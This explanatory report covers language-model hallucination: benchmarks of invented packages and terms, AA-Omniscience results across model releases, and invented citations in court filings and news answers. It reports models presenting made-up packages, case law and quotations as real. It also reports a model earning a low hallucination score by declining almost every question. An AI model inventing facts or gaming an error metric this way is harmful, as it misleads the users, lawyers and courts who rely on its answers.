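If a subject does not exist, there is no fact to store or recall, and the correct response is to say that it does not exist. For *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 impossible programming requests and gave them to 17 open-weight models. Some requests broke a mathematical limit, such as one for a program that counts exactly how many different items appear in a stream of data, using a fixed amount of memory however many there are. Others named something plausible but nonexistent, such as a made-up package (ready-made code that programmers install from a public registry).

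When asked for help with dotenv-vault-lite, an invented package for npm, the main JavaScript registry, 16 of the 17 models tested treated it as real. The largest, DeepSeek-V3.2, supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Such mistakes can be dangerous because an attacker who notices that models recommend an invented name can register it and publish malicious code under it.

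The table shows how often models wrote code for requests that they should have rejected:

| Model size | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible nonexistent things | Invented npm and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Across the 17 models, larger ones were much better at recognising impossible tasks but only somewhat better at recognising plausible invented names. The link between size and errors was clear for the impossible tasks but fell just short of statistical significance for the invented names. Dasu and colleagues conclude that scaling up helps models learn what is impossible but not what does not exist.

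The four smallest models date from 2023 or 2024 and the five largest from 2025 or 2026, so some of the improvement may come from newer training rather than size. The researchers also compressed all models with up to 32 billion parameters to 4 bits per parameter but ran the larger ones at full precision, which may have put the smaller models at a disadvantage.

Dasu and colleagues regard OpenAI's gpt-oss pair as their cleanest comparison, because the two models share a training recipe. The versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters both had an overall rate of 46%. On plausible inventions, the rates were 79% for the smaller model and 80% for the larger. On theoretical impossibilities, the larger model did slightly better, at 26% against 30%, but the difference was only about five requests. So this pair gives little support to either half of the conclusion about scale. The two models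 may also be closer in effective size than in total parameters, since the smaller uses only 3.6 billion parameters for any given word and the larger 5.1 billion.

In the same study, however, Qwen2.5-Coder's overall rate was lower in the larger version, at 37% with 32 billion parameters compared with 69% with 7 billion. Both versions date from 2024 and ran in compressed form. Size evidently can help within a model family, although the overall rates do not show which requests the larger version handled better.

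Only MiniMax-M3, a reasoning model with 428 billion parameters, did much better than the rest on plausible inventions, accepting 31% of them. It still accepted half of the invented npm and Rust packages. It also used up its output limit without answering on 28 of the 361 requests in the full test, including eight that had a good solution.

About two-thirds of the hallucinated responses contained no warning. In another 19%, the model noted that something in the request might not exist or that the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. The models wrongly refused solvable versions of the requests only once in 1,547 responses, so their failure to decline the unsolvable ones did not come from a careful balance between refusing too much and too little.

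### Inventing a package and accepting one

An earlier study of packages was more favourable to larger models, finding that they invented fewer. In *Importing Phantoms*, Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models for help with tasks in JavaScript, Python and Rust, and counted how many replies used at least one package that did not exist. The correlation between the share of such replies and the logarithm of model size was −0.59, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. This figure counts each model three times, once per language, so it is less certain than one from 33 separate models would be.

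The two studies mostly test different skills. Most of the requests from Krishna and colleagues described a task and left the choice of package to the model. A model that can recall more real packages is less likely to make one up in response. Dasu and colleagues put an invented name in the request, so the model had to detect that the name was missing from a registry with up to several million entries. Krishna and colleagues found nearly twice the rate of hallucination in the smaller part of their test that did name nonexistent packages.

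The study's results for individual models also weaken the case that larger models hallucinate less. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 invented packages in 15.24% of replies, and the 70-billion-parameter version did so in 22.78%. Two other models in the study, Dracarys and Nemotron, are versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama with different post-training, and their rates were 12.75% and 1.76%. Post-training changed the rate among models of the same size much more than the increase from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters did.

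### Invented terms and events

For *PHANTOMBENCH*, which covers subjects beyond programming, Jung and Gonen (2026) generated over 60,000 invented terms and names by recombining parts of real ones. For example, "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", and another combination produced a fictional historical event called "Battle for Wagner". They discarded any terms or names that appeared in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens of text. They then asked models whether each remaining item existed, what it meant, when it originated and where it took place or was discovered. They counted any reply that did not abstain as a hallucination.

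The table averages their published rates over terms and names. The last column combines the questions about meaning, date and place, all of which imply that the thing is real.

| | Asked whether it exists | Asked about it as if it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 1.7B | 15.2% | 23.5% |
| Qwen 3, 4B | 5.8% | 15.7% |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 4.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3, 14B | 3.4% | 8.2% |
| Qwen 3, 32B | 5.9% | 22.4% |
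| Llama 3, 8B | 10.9% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 9.4% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.0% | 30.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.1% | 25.2% |

In the Qwen 3 family, errors fell steadily up to 14 billion parameters and then rose sharply at 32 billion. The large Llama model also did much worse than the small one on questions that assumed the thing existed. Gemini 2.5 Pro did a little better than Flash, the lighter model in the same generation, so the reversal does not occur in every family.

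When Jung and Gonen asked directly whether something existed, the largest Qwen and Llama models did about as well as mid-sized or smaller models in the same families. The largest models erred mainly by answering other questions as if the thing existed. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model was better than the small one at saying that an invented term did not exist, yet it explained the meaning of invented terms 51% of the time, compared with 26% for the small model. As with the stored facts in the Wikipedia study, a model can answer one form of question correctly and fail on another.

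A low rate on this test may also reflect general reluctance to answer. The mid-sized models that abstained most often on invented subjects, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models, also tended to abstain more on common ones. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found that 11 contained false information about related subjects.

### Whether partial familiarity invites guessing

In HalluHard, models mostly abstained when asked about invented papers and artworks but gave wrong answers about real, obscure ones. Fan and colleagues attribute this to partial familiarity. A model has no list of the facts it has stored, so it has to rely on cues such as whether a subject seems familiar. It may recognise an obscure artist's name without recalling where the artist exhibited, and still answer with a plausible gallery. Such guesses probably also come from the facts that models had stored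 but could not recall.

The invented packages seem to contradict this account, because models accepted them almost every time despite never having read about them. Their names do contain familiar parts. The invented Rust package serde_ultra, for instance, extends the name of a real package, serde. But familiarity alone doesn't seem to explain the result, since misspelled names of real packages look at least as familiar, and models handled those correctly 86% of the time. Models could correct a misspelled name to that of the real package, which they couldn't do with an invented one.

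Models accepted 94% of invented npm packages, 87% of invented Rust packages and 63% of invented Python packages. The size of the registry might also matter, because npm has nearly 3.4 million packages and an unfamiliar name is therefore weak evidence that a package does not exist. But size does not explain why models accepted more invented packages for Rust than for Python, whose registry is more than three times as large. Familiarity with the programming language does not explain this difference well either, since Python is much more widely used than Rust.

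Models trained for a specialist field provide a rough test of whether familiarity encourages guessing, because they have read more of the field's vocabulary. Jung and Gonen found that a legal version of Mistral hallucinated on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the general model. A biomedical version of Mistral also did worse than the original on invented medical terms, at 76% against 67%. But Google's MedGemma did far better than the general Gemma model, at 47% against 90%, which suggests that familiarity does not always encourage guessing.

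The results by size are just as mixed. A larger model has slight knowledge of more subjects, so the rise in errors for the largest Qwen 3 and Llama 3 models fits the account. But the account does not fit the steady improvement in Qwen 3 from 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters, or the Llama results on subjects from Wikidata, where the 405-billion-parameter model had far more knowledge than the 8-billion-parameter one but still abstained slightly more often.

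The wording of a request also affects whether a model guesses. Dasu and colleagues found that models accepted impossible requests 64% of the time when asked for an example for internal documentation, and 43% of the time when the request came from someone learning the language. Jung and Gonen got more hallucinations from questions that assumed their subject existed. Nearly everything people ask about in everyday use exists, so a model trained to be helpful may learn to accept a question's premise even when it does not recognise the subject.

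Jung and Gonen also found that models which abstained more on invented subjects tended to abstain more on rare real ones, with a correlation of 0.76 across models and types of question. This is compatible with HalluHard, where models treated the two very differently, because a correlation shows only that the two rates rise and fall together. If three models abstained on 50%, 70% and 90% of invented subjects but on 10%, 30% and 50% of rare ones, the correlation would be perfect, even though every model guessed far more often about the rare subjects.

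## Successive releases compared, by independent testers and by developers

A new release usually differs from its predecessor in several ways, so comparing the two can show whether the newer model makes fewer errors, but seldom which change was responsible. The comparison can still distinguish errors avoided by giving more correct answers from errors avoided by guessing less often when the model lacks the answer. Artificial Analysis publishes enough figures from AA-Omniscience, the test behind its hallucination rate, to make this distinction for several commercial models released since 2025.

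### How the Omniscience test works

The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues used a program built on GPT-5 to write the questions from authoritative sources such as official documentation. The program then reworded or removed questions that were ambiguous, too easy or too dependent on one text. For example, a question asking which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law had many possible answers, so the program narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

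Models answer without web search or other tools and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model grades the replies. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton. A reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model says it isn't certain, the question counts as not attempted.

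The grading is more lenient towards hedged answers than SimpleQA's. In one example from the grading instructions, a model replies that it does not know who first proposed a well-known thought experiment in philosophy, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The right answer is Ginet, and the reply counts as not attempted even though it also suggests Goldman.

A wrong answer lowers the net score, which runs from −100 to 100, by as much as a correct one raises it. By the formula in Kalai's paper, guessing is therefore worthwhile only when a model is more than 50% confident. The instructions don't state the size of the penalty, so the models have to infer this threshold.

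Newer models gain little on this test from having read more recent text, because fewer than 2% of the questions first became answerable in 2025. But the way the questions were selected may favor newer models. Jackson and colleagues checked the difficulty of their questions on leading models of the time. If this removed questions those models happened to know, it put them at a disadvantage against later models, which weren't used in the selection. Jackson and colleagues also acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 may suit models from the GPT-5 family.

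### The results in November 2025

Only three of the 36 models at launch had a net score above zero. The table shows one of them, Claude 4.1 Opus, alongside two models that reached similar net scores in very different ways. The share of wrong answers is the Artificial Analysis hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions not answered correctly. For GPT-5 at the "high" reasoning setting, this is 81% of 61%, or 49%.

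| | Accuracy | Share of wrong answers | Wrong share of attempts | Artificial Analysis hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 46% | 48% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 58% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 56% | 81% | −10 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest Artificial Analysis hallucination rate of any model at launch, less than a third of GPT-5's. But when it did answer, it was about as likely to be wrong as GPT-5. Haiku attempted far fewer questions, so it gave fewer than half as many wrong answers and also fewer than half as many correct ones.

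Newer models did not always do better. Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, had a higher net score than Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast, which were newer and stronger on general tests. Jackson and colleagues found that general ability did not reliably predict knowledge or a low hallucination rate. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b, for instance, scored well on the company's index of general ability but poorly on Omniscience because they guessed so often.

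The ranking also varied by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and xAI's Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. A new release with a better overall score may therefore be worse in a particular field.

### Size, and a model that almost never answers

Among models with published parameter counts, accuracy on Omniscience rose clearly with size, but the Artificial Analysis hallucination rate did not consistently fall, which fits the theory described earlier. Jackson and colleagues give the example of Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, which had a better net score than other models of comparable or larger size. In their launch article, Llama 3.1 405B also beat larger versions of Kimi K2 because its hallucination rate was only 51%.

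In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model with one billion parameters, had the lowest Artificial Analysis hallucination rate on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard, at 1%. It comes from OpenBMB, a Chinese lab founded by Tsinghua University's language-processing group and the company ModelBest.

The leaderboard's summary did not give the model's accuracy, but the net score makes it possible to work it out. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026), the net score was −1. If C is accuracy and h is the Artificial Analysis hallucination rate, both as fractions, the share of wrong answers is h × (1 − C), and so:

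net score / 100 = C − h × (1 − C)

Solving for accuracy gives:

C = (net score / 100 + h) / (1 + h)

A net score of −1 and a hallucination rate of 1% imply an accuracy of zero. Both figures are rounded, so the true accuracy could be as high as about 1%, or some 60 correct answers out of 6,000. The net score is negative, so this model, which has the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, gave more wrong answers than right ones.

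Someone asked on the model's download page whether the result was a mistake, since it put a tiny model ahead of the largest commercial ones. OpenBMB replied that it was not necessarily a mistake, but that a small model can get such a rate by often declining to answer, which is why the lab had not advertised the result.

MiniCPM5-1B also shows that how often a model abstains depends little on its size. On 11 May, two weeks before its article on MiniCPM5-1B, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a net score of −85 for another OpenBMB model, with 1.3 billion parameters. That score means the model answered at least 85% of the questions wrongly and at most 7.5% correctly. The two models therefore differed in accuracy by no more than a few points, and almost all of the 84-point gap in net score came from how often they answered.

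OpenBMB's next model was less extreme. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), MiniCPM5-2B, with 2.6 billion parameters, attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% of all questions right, for a net score of −12. The larger Qwen3.5 9B got 16% right but had a net score of −53. From these figures, the small model gave about 20 wrong answers per 100 questions and the larger one about 69. If size determined the number of errors, the larger model should have made fewer. Still, 71% of the small model's attempts were wrong.

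### Leading models from November 2025 to September 2026

Soon after the launch, Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised the best net score on the original questions from 5 to 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had reached 33 by April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 44 in September. Anthropic's Opus models also improved, from 5 for Claude 4.1 Opus to 10 for version 4.5 and 26 for version 4.7.

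Gemini 3 Pro earned its score by answering 54% of the questions correctly, far more than any earlier model. But its Artificial Analysis hallucination rate was 88%, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. That article defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers, which can't be right, since 54% and 88% add up to more than 100%. The proper denominator is the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, which means it answered about 41% of all the questions wrongly and declined to answer very few.

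Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on this without becoming more accurate. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues listed its accuracy at 55% and Gemini 3 Pro's at 56%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's net score of 33 means that only about 22% of its answers were wrong. Google had cut the number of wrong answers nearly in half by getting the model to decline more questions.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, by contrast, was the most accurate model on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard in April 2026, at 57%, but its net score was only 20, so it must have answered 37% of the questions wrongly. It answered many more questions correctly than GPT-5 and so gave fewer wrong answers, but it was slightly more likely to guess when it lacked the answer. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* likewise reported that the model led on general ability but had difficulty distinguishing questions it could answer from those it could not.

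The large fall in guessing at OpenAI came with GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) compared it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both at their maximum reasoning setting. The Artificial Analysis hallucination rate dropped from 92% to 51%, while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The article did not give the accuracies themselves, but they can be estimated from Astra's net score. Astra's net scores at the two next-lower settings were 44 and 43, so 43 is a reasonable assumption for the maximum setting. That would make Astra's accuracy about 62% and Sol's about 58%. If Astra's net score was 40, both estimates would fall by only two points.

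The table gives the results on the original questions, with the figures for Sol and Astra resting on that assumption.

| | Accuracy | Share of wrong answers | Wrong share of attempts | Artificial Analysis hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 39% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 58% | about 38% | about 40% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 62% | about 19% | about 24% | 51% |
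| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 41% | 43% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 29% | 49% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 46% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 26% | 73% |

By the first three measures, the newest model from each company is better than the oldest. The pattern is much less consistent for the Artificial Analysis hallucination rate, which rose in two successive OpenAI releases and then fell with Astra. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 has a considerably higher rate than Claude 4.1 Opus, even though it gives fewer wrong answers. Fable answers many more questions correctly, so it has fewer left to guess on, but it guesses on a larger share of those instead of declining to answer.

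Raising the amount of reasoning from one high setting to the next had little effect. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 56% at "high" and 57% at the next setting up, and Fable 5.1 also gained one point at its top setting. Astra's net score was one point lower at the higher of its two settings. These comparisons cover only high settings, so they don't show how the same models would perform without reasoning.

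### The revised test

By the autumn of 2026 some of the questions had become too easy to separate the leading models. Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 in October, with 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company dropped questions that most models could answer, along with the 600 it had made public in 2025, corrected ambiguous or faulty questions, and added new ones. It now uses GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader, and it warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

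Most models score lower on the new version because it has fewer easy questions, but Fable 5.1's net score rose from 43 to 46. Subtracting a fixed number of points from the old scores would therefore not give the new ones.

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 46, so it answers 22% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't answer correctly, is therefore about 69%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it answers about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly.

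Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest Artificial Analysis hallucination rate, 4%. The summary doesn't give its accuracy or net score, but since Argon is not among the top three, its net score can't be higher than Fable's 46. Its accuracy is therefore at most about 49%, and it answers 2% to 4% of the questions wrongly. Unlike MiniCPM5-1B, which also had a very low rate, Argon may well answer a large share of the questions correctly, though the upper limit on its accuracy doesn't prove that it does.

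| Version 1.1 | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 36% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most about 49% | 2% to 4% | at least about 49% |

Switching from Carbon to Fable would give about 9 more correct answers per 100 questions and 17 more wrong ones. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and how easy it is to check. Fable's lead in accuracy may also overstate its lead in knowledge, because some of its guesses will have been right. If Carbon guessed on every question it now declines and got a quarter of them right, its accuracy would also reach about 68%, but 32% of its answers would be wrong.

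Artificial Analysis includes the Omniscience results in its main ranking of general ability, which gives developers more reason to care about them than if they appeared only in a specialised hallucination test. Accuracy on Omniscience makes up 10% of the ranking, and 100% minus the Artificial Analysis hallucination rate makes up another 5%. Carbon earns about 10.3 of these 15 points. If it guessed on every question as described, it would earn 6.8. The ranking is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, a prominent test on which guessing can lower a model's score. The weighting has an odd effect on the weakest models, since one that declined every question would still earn 5 points.

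### Figures that developers publish about their own models

Developers also test their models before release, and their results can differ considerably from those of outsiders. OpenAI's figures improved unevenly. Its later models o3 and o4-mini made errors more often than o1 on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, OpenAI's test of questions about people. All three are reasoning models, so adding reasoning to a model that had none can't alone explain the rise. The figures improved again with GPT-5, though the small version's improvement on SimpleQA came almost entirely from abstaining more often.

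For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used an internal hallucination test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch announcement and found that the results changed after OpenAI first published it on 3 September 2026:

| Hallucination rate on OpenAI's internal test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| First version, 3 September | 12.2% | 4.2% |
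| Revised version, later that day | 9.4% | 2.0% |
| By the evening of 4 September | 12.2% | 4.2% |

The improvement is about two-thirds in the first version of the figures and nearly four-fifths in the revised one. OpenAI told Forlini that most test results vary by a few percentage points depending on the copy of the model, the software around it and the run. It said its corrections were meant to give the best estimate of how the available models perform. According to a disclaimer in the announcement, each score is the best a model achieved at any reasoning setting, so a user on another setting may see worse results.

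A difference of a few percentage points is large when the rate is only 4%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, pointed out that OpenAI's system card, the technical document published with the model, gives hardly any details of the test and omits the number of questions. With 200 questions, rates of 4.2% and 2% would mean about 8 errors and 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 5,000 questions, they would mean 210 and 100, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. The rates for both models also fell together and then returned to exactly their earlier values, which looks more like a change in the test conditions than random variation.

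Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI was not surprised that scores changed around the time of a launch, because developers are often still settling the model's configuration and the grading then. He wanted companies to state what had changed whenever they revised a result. Not all of OpenAI's revisions favoured its own model; on a medical test, the scores of two Anthropic models went up.

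OpenAI's 4.2% and Artificial Analysis' 51% for Astra are compatible because Omniscience uses questions selected for difficulty and calculates its rate only over those the model did not answer correctly. Astra answered about 19% of all Omniscience questions wrongly, half of Sol's share. Both OpenAI and Artificial Analysis therefore found that Astra makes far fewer errors than its predecessor, but the improvement was larger in OpenAI's own test, which nobody else can check.

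### Web search and supplied documents

Omniscience measures what models can recall without help, but many people use chatbots that can search the web. Search considerably reduced the best models' errors on HalluHard, so Omniscience results probably exaggerate how often these people see a wrong answer to a simple factual question. The results are more relevant to programs that use a model without search.

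A model's own knowledge still matters when it can search. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about "MCP" and clearly means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model without knowledge of the term may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead and base its answer on the wrong pages. A model's tendency to abstain also matters, because a model that detects a gap in its knowledge can look up the answer. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that models like Claude 4.5 Haiku, with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate, may work well with search tools.

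Errors about a supplied document need a separate test. The software company Vectara ranks models by how often their summaries contain statements that the source document does not support. Some reasoning models do worse on this test, even though the document contains the facts they need. A model that has learned more facts, or that declines more quiz questions, will not necessarily write more faithful summaries. Vectara has changed the documents it uses, so a model's old and new rates cannot be compared to show a trend, and the same is true of results from the two versions of Omniscience.

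Artificial Analysis now also penalises such errors in longer work. In the current version of its test of legal tasks, three judging models check each document against the case files. A document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

### How much is knowledge and how much is abstention

The Omniscience figures make it possible to estimate how much each change contributed, because the share of wrong answers is the product of two numbers:

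share of wrong answers = (1 − accuracy) × Artificial Analysis hallucination rate

GPT-5 failed to answer 61% of the questions correctly and gave a wrong answer to 81% of those, so it answered 49% of all questions wrongly. If it had GPT-6 Astra's accuracy but still guessed as often, its share of wrong answers would be 38% × 81%, or about 31%. By this calculation, better knowledge accounts for about 19 points of the drop in wrong answers from GPT-5 to Astra, and less guessing for the remaining 11. Changing the guessing rate first instead attributes 18 points to less guessing and 12 to better knowledge. Averaging the two calculations attributes about 15 points to each.

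The table applies the same method to the other releases on the original set of questions. A minus sign means fewer wrong answers.

| Change of model | Share of wrong answers | Due to accuracy | Due to guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 49% to 37% | −15 | +3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 38% to 19% | −3 | −16 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 49% to 19% | −15 | −15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% to 22% | −1 | −18 |
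| Claude 4.1 Opus to Claude Fable 5.1 | 31% to 24% | −19 | +12 |

GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5, and the newer Claude model on the older one, entirely because they were more accurate. They also guessed more, which cancelled part of the gain. The two sharpest drops in wrong answers between successive models, from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra and from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro, came mainly from the newer model declining to answer more often. If Fable 5.1 had guessed as rarely as Claude 4.1 Opus, only about 16% of its answers would have been wrong.

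The division is approximate. Accuracy includes lucky guesses, so a model that starts to abstain loses a few correct answers, and the method understates its knowledge. The way Jackson and colleagues selected the questions may exaggerate the gains in accuracy since 2025. The two Claude models belong to different product lines, and the Fable results come from a set-up with a fallback model that may have supplied some of the answers.

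## Errors found in courts, news, science and medicine

In tests such as Omniscience and HalluHard, each model receives a known number of questions, so anyone can calculate an error rate. In ordinary use, hallucinations usually come to light because somebody happened to notice them, and nobody counts the correct answers that the same models gave. Turning a count of errors into a rate also requires the number of filings, answers, references or statements that someone checked.

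### Invented citations in court filings

*AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database by Damien Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, usually citations of nonexistent cases. It is the best-known count of such cases, but it has no total to compare them with, so it does not give an error rate. Hiltzik (2025), in *AI ‘hallucinations’ are a growing problem for the legal profession*, put the number of cases at 99 in May 2025. MPR News (2025) reported 206 by July, and Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reported 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

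A running total like this can't fall, however much models improve, so the number of new cases per quarter is more informative. That number fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 cases in the final quarter by 23 November, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter.

Late additions may shrink this decline. The database had 1,455 cases on 17 May, so Charlotin added 879 over the next six months. Based on the quarterly figures, only about 700 decisions date from that period, assuming an even pace within the second quarter. The other 175 or so were probably older decisions that he found late, and the counts for the latest quarters are likely to grow in the same way.

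Even a real rise in new cases would not show that models had got worse, because the count is a product of several things:

recorded cases = filings written with AI × share containing an invented citation × share of those that someone catches × share of those that reach the database

Suppose people write 10,000 filings with AI in one year, 2% contain an invented citation, and half of those end up in the database, making 100 recorded cases. If people write 40,000 such filings the next year, 1% contain an invented citation, and half of those are again recorded, the count doubles to 200 even though the error rate has halved.

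Lawyers' use of AI seems to be rising. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students with summer jobs at law firms) used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The survey leaves out people who represent themselves in court. They account for 60% of the US cases, according to an analysis by the company LawDistrict, described in Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026).

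The decline in 2026 is easier to interpret than the earlier growth. If use kept rising while the count fell, at least one of the other factors multiplied to give the count must have fallen. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. That explanation would fit the HalluHard results, in which web search sharply reduced citations that named nonexistent sources or gave the wrong details. But the count would also fall if lawyers checked their drafts more carefully, or if judges stopped mentioning invented cases in their decisions.

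Comparing error rates between groups also requires a denominator. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, attributes 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected British incidents to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers or law firms. Lee, a barrister, warns that these figures do not show which group makes errors more often.

The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the database suggests specialised legal tools are more reliable than ordinary chatbots. The same caution applies here, since ChatGPT may appear most often simply because more people use it. Magesh and colleagues tested specialised tools directly and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. Those rates are shares of test questions, so they do not measure how many court filings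 contain errors.

### From a first draft to a fine

In one case in the Straits Times article, a Louisiana lawyer used Claude to write a motion to keep evidence out of a personal injury case. A law clerk noticed fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them, then filed the new version without reviewing it. The judge, Jerry Edwards Jr, found seven quotations that either did not appear in the rulings the brief cited or misrepresented them. In May 2026 he fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, though he granted part of the motion.

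In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the opposing lawyers and the court challenged the citations, the lawyers who filed the brief went back to ChatGPT instead of the sources, and submitted text it had written as copies of the opinions.

Charlotin's database doesn't record who caught each error, so it can't show how often judges, clerks or opponents do. It is clearer how they catch them. *Lawyer's "Repeated Claims That the Spurious Citations Resulted from Clerical Errors"* (2025), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes a California appeal court on a lawyer who cited four real case names with false volume and page numbers. The judges did not believe that he had checked them. Searching by number would have found no such cases, and searching by name would have found cases that did not support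 his argument.

LawDistrict classified 3,609 documented errors and found that 53% were invented cases, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations. A reader can expose an invented case by searching for it, but the other two kinds take longer to find because they require reading the decision.

### News answers checked by journalists

Broadcasters have been able to publish error rates for news because they chose the questions and had journalists check the answers. According to Mondo's *AI nas uči pogrešno?*, the BBC reported in February 2025 that it had asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news and told them to use the BBC as a source. It found significant problems in 51% of the answers.

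The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then ran a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of the same four assistants 30 shared questions in 14 languages. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, clear separation of opinion from fact, and opinions added by the assistant. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

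| | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

An answer could count toward the 45% just for giving no sources, so that figure is not a hallucination rate. The 20% of answers with significant accuracy problems is closer to one, although it includes outdated information. Gemini's poor sourcing also raises the 45% figure; the other three assistants average about 34%.

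When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a joke from a satirical radio segment as fact. Its link for the segment led to a video from the British newspaper *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. Gemini had also added words to a quotation. A reader could have found that the link was wrong by clicking on it, but would have needed the segment's transcript to notice the added words.

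The journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The number of hosts is a stable fact of the kind that Omniscience tests. A death toll changes as the news develops, so a model that has memorised more facts won't necessarily give a better answer.

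To compare results over time, the EBU and BBC used only the BBC's own answers. The share with significant problems fell from 51% in the first study to 37% in the second. This drop is only a rough measure of improvement, because the studies used different sets of questions and the second switched to the free versions of the assistants. The raters worked for organisations that want more control over how AI companies use their content. That might make them strict, but it does not obviously explain why the later answers did better.

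The assistants also declined fewer questions, 3% in the first study and 0.5% (17 of 3,113) in the second. The EBU and BBC take this as a sign that assistants have become more willing to answer whether or not they can do it well. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier models, but the change here is small. Even if every newly answered question had produced a bad answer, that would add only two or three bad answers per 100, far fewer than the overall drop in bad answers between the two studies.

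These results are too old to show how the latest assistants perform. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still using the 2025 figures in July 2026.

### Invented references in published papers

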